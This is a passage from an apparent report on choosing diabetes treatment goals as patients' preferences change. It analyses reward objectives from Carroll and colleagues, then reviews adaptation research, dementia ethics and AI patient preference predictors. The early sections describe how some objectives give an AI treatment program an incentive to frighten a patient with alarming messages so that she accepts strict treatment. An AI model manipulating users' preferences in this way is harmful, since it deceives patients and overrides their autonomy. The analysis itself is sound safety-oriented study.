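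This gives clinics reason to look for improvements in alarms, dose timing or carbohydrate counting before arguing about the target, but it is a poor reason to leave the target unchanged. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction may often be the only plan that passes, and say that in that case designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

### Lock-in

Under Initial reward, the program simply imposes strict treatment for all four years, which is why this objective looked harmless in the table. That plan is worth only 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2 points when each year is judged by what Joan wanted that year, compared with 6 for the plan that changes when her preferences do. Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for a system entrenching the preferences it started with, and they show that the loss to the person's later self has no upper limit.

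But Joan can refuse treatment, and once the model includes her refusal, initial reward is no longer harmless in the other respect either. Without messages, she will insist on relaxed treatment at 60 and 61, which is worth nothing by her preferences at 58, so the total is 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4. With messages, she accepts strict treatment and the total is 7. A program built to follow her past preference therefore has an incentive to frighten her into changing her present one, because it cannot override her refusal.

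A designer can instead have the program plan afresh each year and score all the remaining years by the preference Joan holds at that point. This is the most direct way to write "follow the present preference" as a formula. If the program plans as if her current preference will keep determining her treatment, it gives strict treatment at 58 and 59 and relaxed treatment from 60, and it sends no messages. Better prediction makes the program more likely to interfere. If it foresees her change of mind, it will send messages at 59, because by the preference she then holds, the remaining years are worth 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 without messages and 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 with them.

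Planning afresh at each review also doesn't undo changes the system has already made to a patient's preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' conspiracy example, the man who has become a believer tells the program at each review that he wants to keep believing. Joan might similarly ask for strict control at 60 and 61 after a frightening year at 59. Her answers would be consistent and sincere, and they would pass every test for noise. The clinic could see that something was wrong only if it knew what the program had told her.

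Initial reward can even push a person away from her first preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A program that scores everything by that ambition steers him into poetry and keeps him there. Strict control can have a similar effect if years of pursuing it wear the patient out.

### Short and long horizons

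In the example, the messages pay off only if the program looks far enough ahead. They cost 1 point when Joan is 59 and gain 1 point in each later year. With real-time reward, the totals are:

| Years in the plan | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 20 | 22 | 39 |

Over twenty years, the messages would still produce a net gain if sending them lost 17 points instead of 1. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for problems with two reward functions, where only the system's action can cause the change from one to the other and nothing can reverse it. If the long-run average score is higher after the influence than it could be without it, influence will earn more real-time reward once the horizon is long enough. Diabetes treatment lasts for decades, so the result is quite relevant to it.

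A short horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Suppose the program can tell Joan that her readings are fine whatever they are. She is pleased this week, but stops trusting the program when her next HbA1c comes back at 9%. A program that plans one week ahead would reassure her every time, while one that plans a year ahead would score higher by telling her the truth. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with clickbait, headlines that draw a click and then disappoint, and note that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid it.

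No horizon prevents every kind of influence. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, influence becomes possible with a horizon of two steps but increases the system's reward only with horizons of six to fifteen steps. Lengthening the horizon to remove false reassurance could therefore introduce scare messages.

A program can also act on a longer horizon than its design suggests. Each week, it might send the message with the best predicted HbA1c a year later. Carroll and colleagues show that if the company keeps retraining the predictions on data from the program's own use, then under fairly mild assumptions the program moves towards the policy a long-term planner would have chosen. This happens even though the program does no planning and its designer may describe it as short-sighted. Someone judging such a product should ask what it predicts and how often the company retrains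 it, as well as how far ahead it plans.

### Leaving the weights open

All eight objectives build a choice of preferences into the program before it calculates anything. Another approach is to calculate the best treatment for every possible preference, then look up the patient's treatment when she states her preference.

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, developed an algorithm for doing this over a series of treatment decisions. The basic idea is easiest to see with one decision and two outcomes. Suppose each regimen has a score for protection and a score for ease, and *w* is the weight that Joan gives to protection:

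score = w × protection + (1 − w) × ease

With some invented scores, the results are:

| Regimen | Protection | Ease | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump, strict target | 10 | 2 | Above 0.57 |
| Pump, relaxed target | 7 | 6 | Between 0.29 and 0.57 |
| Tablets only | 2 | 8 | Below 0.29 |
| Older insulin regimen | 6 | 5 | Never |

If Joan's weight on protection falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the recommendation moves from the first row to the second without anyone retraining the system. Her doctor can also see how close that weight is to the point where the recommendation changes. No weight on protection makes the older insulin regimen the best choice, so the system never recommends it.

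A series of decisions is harder, because the value of today's treatment depends on the choices that follow it, and the best later choices depend on *w* too. Lizotte and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last decision and computes the results for all the weights at once. With three outcomes, the possible weights fill a triangle, which the algorithm divides into regions, each with its own best treatment. Lizotte and colleagues used it to build an example decision aid for schizophrenia that covers symptoms, weight gain and quality of life.

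Even when the preference weight is left open, the value of a first treatment at *w* = 0.7 normally assumes that the patient will still have that weight at later decisions. When Joan's preference weight changes, she gets the right recommendation from then on, but the program didn't allow for the change when it chose her earlier treatment. In effect, it replans using her current preference. It has no score that rises when she changes her mind, so this kind of objective creates no incentive for it to persuade her.

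#### Estimating the weights from a questionnaire

Few patients could say that their weight on protection is 0.4. Butler and colleagues estimated it from yes-or-no questions and used the result to choose between two treatments at a single decision. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, extend this to several decisions with more than two treatments, and allow the preference to differ each time. They score each stage of treatment as

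Φ(H) × efficacy + (1 − Φ(H)) × freedom from side effects

H is the preference inferred from the questionnaire, and the function Φ converts it to a weight between 0 and 1. When H is 0, the two outcomes count equally. When H is 1, Φ(H) is 0.84, so efficacy counts about five times as much as the other outcome. The method then works backwards from the last stage and builds a decision tree for each stage.

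Zhong and Wang tested the method on simulated patients who answered ten questions. With 300 patients and one choice between two treatments, it found the best treatment for 87.1% of them, compared with 70.6% for Butler and colleagues' method. With 1,000 patients, the figures were 96.6% and 77.3%. The simulated data followed a tree-shaped rule, which favours a method that builds trees, and real patients' answers may be less neat.

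A designer should check whether the finished rule takes the patient's questionnaire answers as input. In the version that Zhong and Wang tested, the tree divides patients by their characteristics, and the questionnaire only affects how the method scores outcomes while building the tree. Two patients with the same characteristics would get the same recommendation even if they gave opposite answers. Butler and colleagues' rule also takes the answers as input, so a new answer can change the recommendation without retraining. Zhong and Wang's general formula would allow this too, if the tree could also divide patients by their answers.

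Zhong and Wang's total is a form of real-time reward, since it weights each stage by the preferences the patient reports then. Their program chooses only treatments, so it can't send alarming messages. But if patients on one drug tended to become more tolerant of side effects, the total could in principle count that change in the drug's favor.

*Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023) describes a method that keeps the estimate of preferences separate from the model of how treatments affect outcomes, so a clinic could update one without changing the other. The method also sets a limit on how much worse the treatment can be because of uncertainty about the preferences, which a clinic could use to decide when to give another questionnaire. In simulations, the method did better than a rule that aims for the patient's last reported satisfaction, a target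 that resembles final reward.

The weights can also come from doctors' past decisions. *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* assumes that doctors try to do what is best by each patient's own values, and treats their prescriptions as rough evidence of those values. This would be risky in diabetes because doctors rarely deintensify treatment, and a program trained on their records could wrongly infer from this habit that many patients prefer strict control.

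### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Most recent proposals accept that software will influence people and try to limit how. Keswani and colleagues discuss asking people for their reasons. They also discuss updating the objective continually, because they argue that any first version leaves out some of what people care about.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and treat the course of a person's preferences as something that designers have to govern. Their model separates θ, what the person wants, from *b*, what she believes. It also separates the program's actions from the way it presents information and asks questions, which designers control. The program tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole period, but only with policies that satisfy five constraints:

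| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values, added up over time, stays below a set limit |
| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction at the end, looking back on the whole course, stays below a set limit |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay within a set distance of where they would have been under a baseline policy, both in total and at each step |
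| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the beliefs behind her preferences do not grow, on average |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the program is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open |

The reflective endorsement constraint permits the alarming messages to Joan, because at 61 the alarmed Joan is glad that she stayed strict. It therefore shares the weakness of final reward. The bounded influence constraint can rule the messages out. If favouring control counts as 1 and favouring ease as 0, the messages move her by 1 in each of the last two years, so any total limit below 2 excludes them.

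Epistemic integrity addresses the problem that the eight formulas could not solve. It rules out messages that exaggerate the patient's risk, because they make her beliefs less accurate, but allows a true report of early eye damage. The program can distinguish the two only because the model records beliefs separately. The constraint would also allow messages that are accurate but relentless, so it isn't enough on its own.

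The true report might still break the limit on influence, since it also changes what Joan wants. Whether it does depends on the baseline. If the baseline is no contact at all, even honest news counts as influence. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational program might use a human tutor as its baseline. For Joan, the equivalent would be a good diabetes nurse, who would have told her about her eyes but would not have sent the scare message.

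*Constructive Alignment* is a workshop paper that sketches a framework but does not test it experimentally. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the distance measure and the baseline for others to specify, and say that each involves a value judgement. They criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too readily, but their own limits could have the same effect if a designer set them low enough. A useful principle in the proposal is that a system should meet stricter requirements the more it can influence people. A dose calculator would then face much looser requirements than a companion app that talks to the patient every day.

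Kanwal and Tran's evidence for such influence comes largely from outside medicine. In one experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, for example, changing which posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. The Chicago interviews, in which facts about the timing of benefits changed many patients' answers, are closer to what a health chatbot does. A chatbot that chooses which facts to mention, and in what order, could change patients' choices in the same way. The interviews are indirect evidence, though, because a human interviewer gave the information and nobody was trying to persuade the patients.

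### Dosing rules and learning agents

UpDoc and the insulin pumps adjust doses towards a stored target, and their dose calculations don't model what the patient wants. If Joan chose the target herself, the program works like initial reward until somebody edits the target. If the target is a company default, the program is closer to privileged reward, with the company's view as the privileged one. Changing Joan's mind would not raise the program's score, because the score doesn't depend on her opinions. The danger at this level is lock-in, where an old target stays in place because nobody updates it. The remedy is to let her current preference replace the stored one at each review.

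Open weights would also suit today's products. A company could calculate in advance the best target for each balance of protection and ease, and the clinician could look up the target that matches Joan's answer and enter it as an ordinary setting. The dose logic would stay deterministic, as the FDA requires of UpDoc. ParetoUD is useful for software updates. If a change cuts false alarms without affecting glucose, the company can reasonably give it to everybody, but it should wait for each patient's answer before making a change that trades protection for ease.

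Real-time reward, final reward and natural shifts reward matter once a program learns from results over months and can choose what to say. Even with fixed dosing rules, the problem remains if a language model talks with the patient, as in the heart failure agents ARPA-H is funding. If a company trained that model on patients' ratings of each conversation, it would be using something like final reward. If it trained the model on adherence, the objective would include none of Joan's preferences, and any message that made her accept more treatment would raise the score.

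A simpler safeguard than any of the eight formulas is to stop the agent from choosing its messages by their effect on the score. Clinicians can instead write the rules for when to send a warning and how to word it. Without the alarming messages, real-time reward gives Joan two strict years and then two relaxed ones, as she would have wanted. The treatment itself may still change what she wants, since people get used to a pump or grow sick of it, and no rule about messages will prevent that. A company could measure this effect by randomly assigning patients to the agent or to usual care and comparing what the two groups say they want a year later.

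## Estimating preferences a patient cannot state

Joan accepts a somewhat higher chance of kidney failure at 80 when she chooses 8% over 7% at 65. She knows how much the pump bothers her today, but she has never been on dialysis and can only guess how much she would mind it. Dementia is a different problem, because a patient who once had clear wishes may no longer be able to explain what he wants. Doctors, relatives and computer programs can estimate a patient's preferences in such cases, but the estimates are often wrong. Even when an estimate is good, the clinic still has to decide what to do with it.

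### Mood on dialysis

Diabetes is a leading cause of kidney failure. Many patients then need haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, usually for about three hours three times a week. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 people on this treatment with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, each person carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments through the day. Each time, they rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant), so the averages did not depend on memory. They also estimated their mood in a typical week and imagined living on dialysis.

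| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured over the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

The healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about 1.05 points, from 0.67 to −0.38. The measured gap in mood between the groups was 0.13, too small to be statistically reliable. With so few people, the true gap could be as large as 0.3, still less than a third of what the healthy group predicted. The patients also overestimated the difference, predicting that they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above what healthy people reported.

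Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, though those who declined reported about the same average mood on a questionnaire. The participants had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average, so the results offer little evidence about the first weeks of treatment. Riis and colleagues also excluded blind patients, which matters here because long-standing diabetes can damage both the eyes and the kidneys. They could not rule out that people who have been ill for years mean something more modest by "pleasant", but they doubted it, because in their other work patients still rated their condition higher than outsiders did when the scales had clearer definitions.

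Patients can have a near-normal mood and still mind being on dialysis. In an older comparison that Riis and colleagues cite, patients rated their quality of life on dialysis at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. If full health is 1, preventing a year of dialysis is worth 0.61 QALYs by the healthy people's guess and 0.44 by the patients' ratings, or 28% less. A designer who used the healthy people's guess in a model of Joan's treatment would therefore estimate a larger benefit from strict control than one who used the patients' ratings.

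### The disability paradox

Sociologists found a similar gap between outsiders' expectations and patients' reports. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent. Almost half did not, which people often forget when they cite the study. Those who were doing well tended to talk about a balance between body, mind and spirit and about good relationships with other people.

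Later research has challenged both the paradox and the idea that people adapt fully. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, a 2024 Australian study, describes researcher Tom Koch's objection that the high ratings may not be paradoxical, since money, social support and ways of coping could account for them. It also cites evidence that people who become disabled when young or old tend to decline more steeply than those disabled in midlife. Joan would probably develop complications late in life, so she might adapt less than the average suggests.

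Interviews at one point in time cannot show how far a person's well-being fell before it recovered. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) used data that followed the same people over time, and estimated that those who became disabled recovered roughly 30–50% of their lost well-being, depending on how severe the disability was. That is much less recovery than the dialysis study suggests, but the two studies looked at different conditions and used different measures, and the dialysis study had no record of its patients' moods before they fell ill. A careful forecast is that Joan would probably feel better than she now fears, but perhaps worse than before.

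### Projection bias

Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin offered a general account of such errors in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). They proposed that people understand which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. In their simplest model, a person's prediction is a mixture of how she will really feel and how she feels now:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

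If α is 0, she predicts perfectly, and if it is 1, she assumes nothing will change. Suppose the burden of Joan's pump is 0.025 now and will fall to 0.01 as she gets used to it. With an α of 0.4, she will predict a burden of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.016. This is about the break-even burden calculated earlier for someone diagnosed at 65, so with any larger α she would turn down a treatment she would later have found worthwhile.

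Much of the evidence for this model concerns states that change within hours or days. For example, hungry office workers choose less healthy snacks to eat the following week, and people buy more convertibles in fine weather. But fine weather may also increase sales by drawing attention to the car's roof, even if buyers correctly predict their future tastes. This evidence gives less support for applying the model to adaptation over several years, and nobody can measure α directly for an individual patient.

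Linda Levine and colleagues argued more broadly in 2012 that many studies of emotional forecasts exaggerate the errors, because researchers ask people to predict how they will feel about an event and later ask how they feel in general. People predicted their feelings much more accurately when the two questions matched. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had done much of the original work, replied that the bias was real. Levine's objection mostly doesn't apply to the dialysis study, since everyone estimated their general mood on the same scale. But the healthy people had just read a description of dialysis, which may have kept their attention on it.

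### Contentment or lowered expectations

Suppose Joan ends up on dialysis and is fairly content. Her contentment could mean that her fear at 65 was mistaken and deserved less weight, or that she has stopped hoping for much.

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the classic account of the second view in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people in lasting poverty may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their contentment is a poor measure of how well they are doing. *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic*, a 2025 study of patients on ventilators after spinal cord injury, suggests that adjusted expectations may help explain the patients' optimism, though it does not treat this as a reason to disbelieve them.

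Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes on disability, objected in 2009 to applying Elster's idea to disabled people. If outsiders assume that a disabled life must be bad, they can dismiss any report to the contrary as a symptom, and no testimony could change their minds. This objection has some support, since the dialysis patients estimated their own moods accurately and it was the healthy people who misjudged.

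Paul Menzel and colleagues (2002) made the dispute easier to resolve by splitting adaptation into parts. A patient may learn new skills, take up activities that suit her condition, or change her goals. She may also lower her expectations, become more stoical, or deny how ill she is. Joan's mood score will be the same whether she has learned to plan a holiday around dialysis sessions, which is a real improvement in her life, or has forgotten what it was like to travel freely, which is not.

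It also matters what Joan was afraid of. The patients' moods are good evidence that she is wrong if, at 65, she dreads dialysis because she expects to be miserable, but they are barely relevant if she dreads being tied to a machine and unable to look after her grandchildren. Riis and colleagues also allow that people may value meaning, achievement and identity independently of mood. The clinic should therefore ask what the fear is about before treating later contentment as evidence that it was mistaken.

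### A forecast as information or as a vote

The clinic could tell Joan how people in her position came to feel and let her decide. Or it could give her predicted preference its own weight in the calculation, alongside the preference she states.

If the doctor tells her, she can judge how much those people resemble her. This corrects a belief without overruling her values. Di Palma and colleagues point to a review of 67 studies on AI and patients' values, which found that many tools predict preferences but few help patients work out their own. Presenting a forecast as information is at least an attempt to help them do so. The doctor should include the spread as well as the average, since perhaps a third of the patients who began insulin in Hermanns and colleagues' study thought no better of it three months later.

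However, information may not be enough. The dialysis patients had lived through adaptation and still underestimated it, so a few sentences from a doctor may not persuade someone who is frightened. This is the best argument for counting the forecast as a vote, because Joan at 80 will bear the consequences but can't take part in the discussion, and Joan at 65 may represent her poorly.

The vote has serious drawbacks. It is based on other people's experience, and Joan has already disproved one such prediction by still disliking the pump at 65. It can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose she hears the forecast and lowers her estimate of the burden over the coming years from 0.025 to 0.018. She still declines, because 0.018 is above the break-even burden of 0.016. If a program then averages her figure, which already reflects the forecast, with a projected 0.01, it gets 0.014 and recommends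 treatment.

Designers can also bias a program by forecasting only some kinds of adaptation. People get used to injections, which strengthens the case for strict control, but they also get used to complications, which weakens it. NICE's model leaves out the burden of injecting because that burden tends to fade. A program that did the same, and estimated the harm of complications from healthy people's fears, would be biased towards treatment in both respects.

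If a patient can understand the information, telling her is better than relying on a vote. A vote is useful mainly for setting a provisional default when she has no view.

### A patient with diabetes and dementia

Arthur, another invented patient, is 82 and has had type 2 diabetes for twenty years. At 68, after his brother went blind from the disease, he wrote that he wanted his HbA1c kept below 7% for life, even if he later lost his mental capacity and objected. He now has moderate dementia and lives in a care home. Every evening he pushes away the nurse who comes to inject his insulin, and he can't follow her explanation of what it is for.

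Ronald Dworkin argued for honouring earlier wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, in freedom from pain, comfort and pleasure, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes a life good as a whole. Someone with advanced dementia still has both, but can no longer judge the critical ones. Dworkin held that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions, so a person who has lost that ability cannot cancel the decisions he made while he had it. Dworkin's best-known case is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. He imagined that she had earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness, and argued that respecting her autonomy would mean following it.

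The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She pointed out that many people have no overall plan for their lives that a directive could protect. Healthy people who write directives may also know little about dementia, and by the time they learn what it is like, they can no longer revise their directives. Dresser also thought that dementia might change someone so much that the earlier person's authority over the present one becomes doubtful. In her view, carers should look after Margo as she is now, enjoying her days. For Arthur, this means giving great weight to his distress each evening.

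Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) took a position between the two, arguing that many people in the earlier stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things even after they lose their sense of their life as a whole, though they may need help acting on those values. If Arthur still cares about something beyond comfort, such as being treated as a grown man in front of the other residents, his resistance may express a value.

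When Arthur pushes a hand away, it is hard to know why. He may object to the insulin, to cold fingers, or to a stranger lifting his shirt. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) recommend finding out what incapacitated patients want now, as far as they can express it, because their current wishes are a clue to their earlier ones and may deserve consideration in their own right.

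Arthur's note has less legal force than he intended. In England and Wales, a person can use a valid advance decision to refuse treatment but not to demand it. Whoever decides for him must act in his best interests and consider his past and present wishes and feelings.

Many places instead use substituted judgement, which asks a relative to decide as the patient would have done. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question, what the patient would choose in the present circumstances if he had capacity, and a moral claim that his carers ought to follow the answer. The factual question already helps with Arthur. At 68 he aimed for 7% to protect his eyes. At 82 he has less time to benefit, low blood sugar is more dangerous for him, and the ADA sets no figure for patients with moderate dementia. Had he been able to weigh these facts, he might well have dropped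 the target himself.

Much of the conflict may then disappear. If a tablet or a weekly injection can prevent symptoms of high glucose, Arthur's carers can respect what he was trying to achieve and avoid a struggle every evening. They could not avoid the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser if he had type 1 diabetes, because he would die without insulin. They would have to ask whether he would have wanted to go on living in this condition, and whether a life with forced injections is good for him now.

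### Stability of end-of-life wishes

The case for following an old wish is weaker if people often change such wishes while they still have capacity. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed studies of end-of-life preferences in 2014 and found that in 17 of the 24 with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more pessimistic summary of the research, that only 70% are stable. In the 2014 review, seriously ill patients had more stable preferences than older people in reasonable health, and wishes to forgo treatment were more stable than wishes to receive it. Arthur's note is less reliable on both counts, because he was fairly well when he wrote it and was asking for more treatment.

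Patients' wishes can also change within months. Etkind and colleagues later followed frail Londoners for six months, and only 61% gave stable ratings of how important it was to extend life.

Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would choose. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that they predicted patients' treatment choices correctly 68% of the time. Their predictions were no more accurate when patients had picked their own representative or discussed their wishes beforehand. Prince and colleagues put the error rate at between a third and a half, and note that families often favour prolonging life because of guilt, religious belief or unrealistic hopes.

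### Predictors built from surveys and personal records

These results led researchers to ask whether a computer could do better. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model based on a large survey. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, the survey would record people's age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, along with the treatment they would want in imagined situations. For a patient who can no longer speak for himself, the model would use the choices of similar people to report the probability that he would want a given treatment.

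Critics objected that Arthur is not a statistical average of retired men. Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 by proposing a personalised version. They would take a large language model trained on general text and train it further on material from or about one person, such as emails, health records, interviews or questionnaires. The designer chooses how much of the model to adjust and how many times to train it on the new material. If the adjustment is too small, the model may give the most common opinion in its general training data instead of the person's own. Earp and colleagues regard this as an engineering problem that experiments can solve.

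Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who were among those who doubted that the personalised version would work, later helped build the first working predictor based on machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). The predictor used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, another on the kind of data found in health records, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted the participants' choices better than their partners did.

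In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, a sample of one patient's choices between two treatments and asked it to predict others. The 50 patients were simulated from the answers of real people who had had cancer. Accuracy was 53% after five sample choices, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It rose to 64% after ten and soon levelled off. The model did better when the two treatments differed more.

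| Predictor | What it predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss survey models | Wish for resuscitation | Up to 70.6% correct |
| GPT-4 with 28 sample choices | 20 further treatment choices per simulated patient | 70.5% with fixed samples, 69.9% with random ones |
| Relatives, for comparison | Treatment choices in imagined situations | 68% |

NUS Medicine's project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports a higher figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype of a predictor that learns from a person's responses to medical scenarios. The page gives no sample size and does not describe the test. If participants saw the prototype's suggestion before stating their own preference, the figure would partly measure persuasion.

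Another widely quoted figure, about 85%, is for language models based on long interviews about people's lives. The models matched about 69% of people's actual answers to questions about general attitudes, which is about 85% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

Seventy per cent sounds poor, but people's own inconsistency limits what any predictor can achieve. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 76.4% of choices between two options were the same after two weeks. Suppose a person gives her usual answer with probability *p* on each occasion. Two answers match when both are usual or both are unusual, so

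p² + (1 − p)² = 0.764, which gives p ≈ 0.86

A program that perfectly predicted everyone's usual answers would therefore be right about 86% of the time in such a survey. The best results for treatment choices are roughly halfway between that maximum and a coin toss. For resuscitation, a tougher comparison than a coin toss would be a rule that always guesses the more popular answer. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, that rule would be right 65% of the time.

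### Arguments over predictors

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) collects the arguments from 16 publications, half of them short commentaries. Supporters expect better predictions, less strain on relatives and less spending on unwanted treatment. Critics made more arguments, but several concern privacy or bias and would apply to most medical AI.

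A more specific objection concerns autonomy. People form and revise their preferences for reasons, and a program that finds correlations may reproduce a preference without the reasons for it. Earp and colleagues reply that it is useful to know whether a patient wanted treatment even if nobody knows why. They add that a language model could point to evidence, and the family could then judge how strong it is. In their example, the patient had once emailed a man whose father could not communicate after a stroke, and had written that he would never want to be kept alive like that.

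Refolo and colleagues also found the objection that patients have preferences about how others should decide for them. Arthur might have wanted his daughter to choose, even if she might choose wrongly. A predictor that reports only his likely choice of treatment would miss this, although a designer could train it to predict that preference too. Another concern is that doctors would use the prediction to overrule families. Earp and colleagues want relatives and clinicians to treat it as one piece of evidence, and they compare its failings with those of the relatives who now decide alone. This is a fair reply to people who demand certainty, but it is less convincing as a reply to the concern about overruling families, because a doctor can easily end a discussion by pointing to a percentage on a screen.

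Patients seem to like the idea of using a preference predictor. In a survey of 1,169 people that Refolo and colleagues describe, 78.9% would want a predictor used if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. Of 26 people with experience of deciding for a relative, 21 were in favour. The five opponents thought the patient's best interests should come before a guess about what the patient would choose.

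A car accident is an easier case than Arthur's, though, because an unconscious man has no present wishes that conflict with his earlier ones. Predictors aim to reconstruct what the patient wanted when he last had capacity, so anyone who uses one to settle Arthur's treatment has already sided with Dworkin. Dresser could accept that the prediction was perfectly accurate and still deny that it should decide Arthur's treatment this evening. Dementia also makes the training data harder to choose. Recent records are normally the most useful, but Arthur's judgement faded over several years, so someone would have to pick a date after which to exclude his words from the data.

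### Testing predictors on preferences that changed

None of the tests in the table checked whether a predictor still matched the same person's preferences after an illness or a change of mind. The Swiss models' predictions were compared with survey answers, and GPT-4's with other choices by the same simulated patients. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises work in this field for ignoring how time, setting and relationships affect preferences, and Prince and colleagues also warn that AI could miss later changes. NUS Medicine says its predictor captures how priorities shift between situations, but that is different from tracking how one person's priorities change over the years.

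The closest evidence comes from Keswani and colleagues, who found that their models generally became less accurate over time for people with unstable views. However, the participants were judging strangers, in sessions only days apart.

A rough calculation shows what a change could do to a predictor's accuracy. Take a choice between two options, a program that was right about 70% of people when it was trained, and a quarter of people who have since reversed their answer. If the program's mistakes have nothing to do with who changed, its accuracy is now

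0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60

Repeating each person's last recorded answer would be right 75% of the time. Where a clinic has such an answer, a predictor needs to beat that figure to be worth using. But a program could score 77% overall by being right about 72 of the 75 people whose answers stayed the same and only 5 of the 25 whose answers changed, so researchers should report accuracy for the two groups separately.

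Earp and colleagues suggest a better test, in which researchers would find people who are about to lose capacity, predict their preferences from older data, and compare the predictions with what those people say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. This could work for patients facing major surgery. Patients with dementia usually do not recover, and even a patient who recovers from another illness may have changed because of it.

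They also report a proposal by other researchers that avoids much of the problem. The program could draft an advance directive for a person to correct while she still has capacity. At 75, Joan could read in the draft that she would want strict control for life, cross that out, and write that she would rather nobody woke her at night.

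## Deciding when to ask again and how to act on the answer

Joan can correct her glucose target, like a draft directive, only if somebody shows it to her. The clinic needs rules for when to ask her again and how much to change based on her answer. If it never asks again, it will keep treating her according to an old answer, but asking every week will add to the burden she complains about.

### What happens when nobody asks

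Asiri, Cahyaningsih and colleagues (2026), in *A Five-Year Study on Treatment Changes in Hypoglycemia-Associated Medications*, used Dutch pharmacy records to follow 25,057 people with type 2 diabetes. They looked at insulin and sulfonylureas, the drugs most likely to cause hypoglycaemia. After five years, 21.2% had moved to more of this treatment, 11.9% had moved to less, and 66.9% had not changed.

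The 11.9% understates how often patients taking these drugs cut back, because at least 41% of the patients began on neither drug and had nothing to reduce. Among those who did take one, at least a fifth had cut back after five years. But the study included only people who stayed in the database for the full period, so it left out anyone who died, and some of those people probably had the most reason to cut back.

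The figures are more worrying for patients at high risk of hypoglycaemia, who make up about a quarter of the total. In *Screening for Hypoglycaemia Risk and Medication Changes in Diabetes Patients*, which used the same risk score, fewer than 9% of high-risk patients stopped insulin or a sulfonylurea within a year. *Feasibility of implementing an intervention in general practice for deprescribing* estimates that about 20% of older Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes receive too much of these drugs. It lists obstacles including lack of time, patients' fear of cutting back, and the view that someone without symptoms needs no change. Estimates of overtreatment depend heavily on the definition, and the Cleveland Clinic researchers classed nearly half their older patients as below goal.

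Treatment changes more often when someone is responsible for changing it. Gilliam, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacist Intervention for Safer Prescribing in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 200 Californian adults at high risk of hypoglycaemia to usual care or to calls from a pharmacist. The pharmacist read their records, talked to them by phone for about 45 minutes, and followed a written guide for resetting glucose targets and changing drugs. After six months, 28% of the pharmacist group had stopped a sulfonylurea, mealtime insulin or mixed insulin, compared with 16% in usual care. The difference has a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 24 percentage points, so the true effect could be very small.

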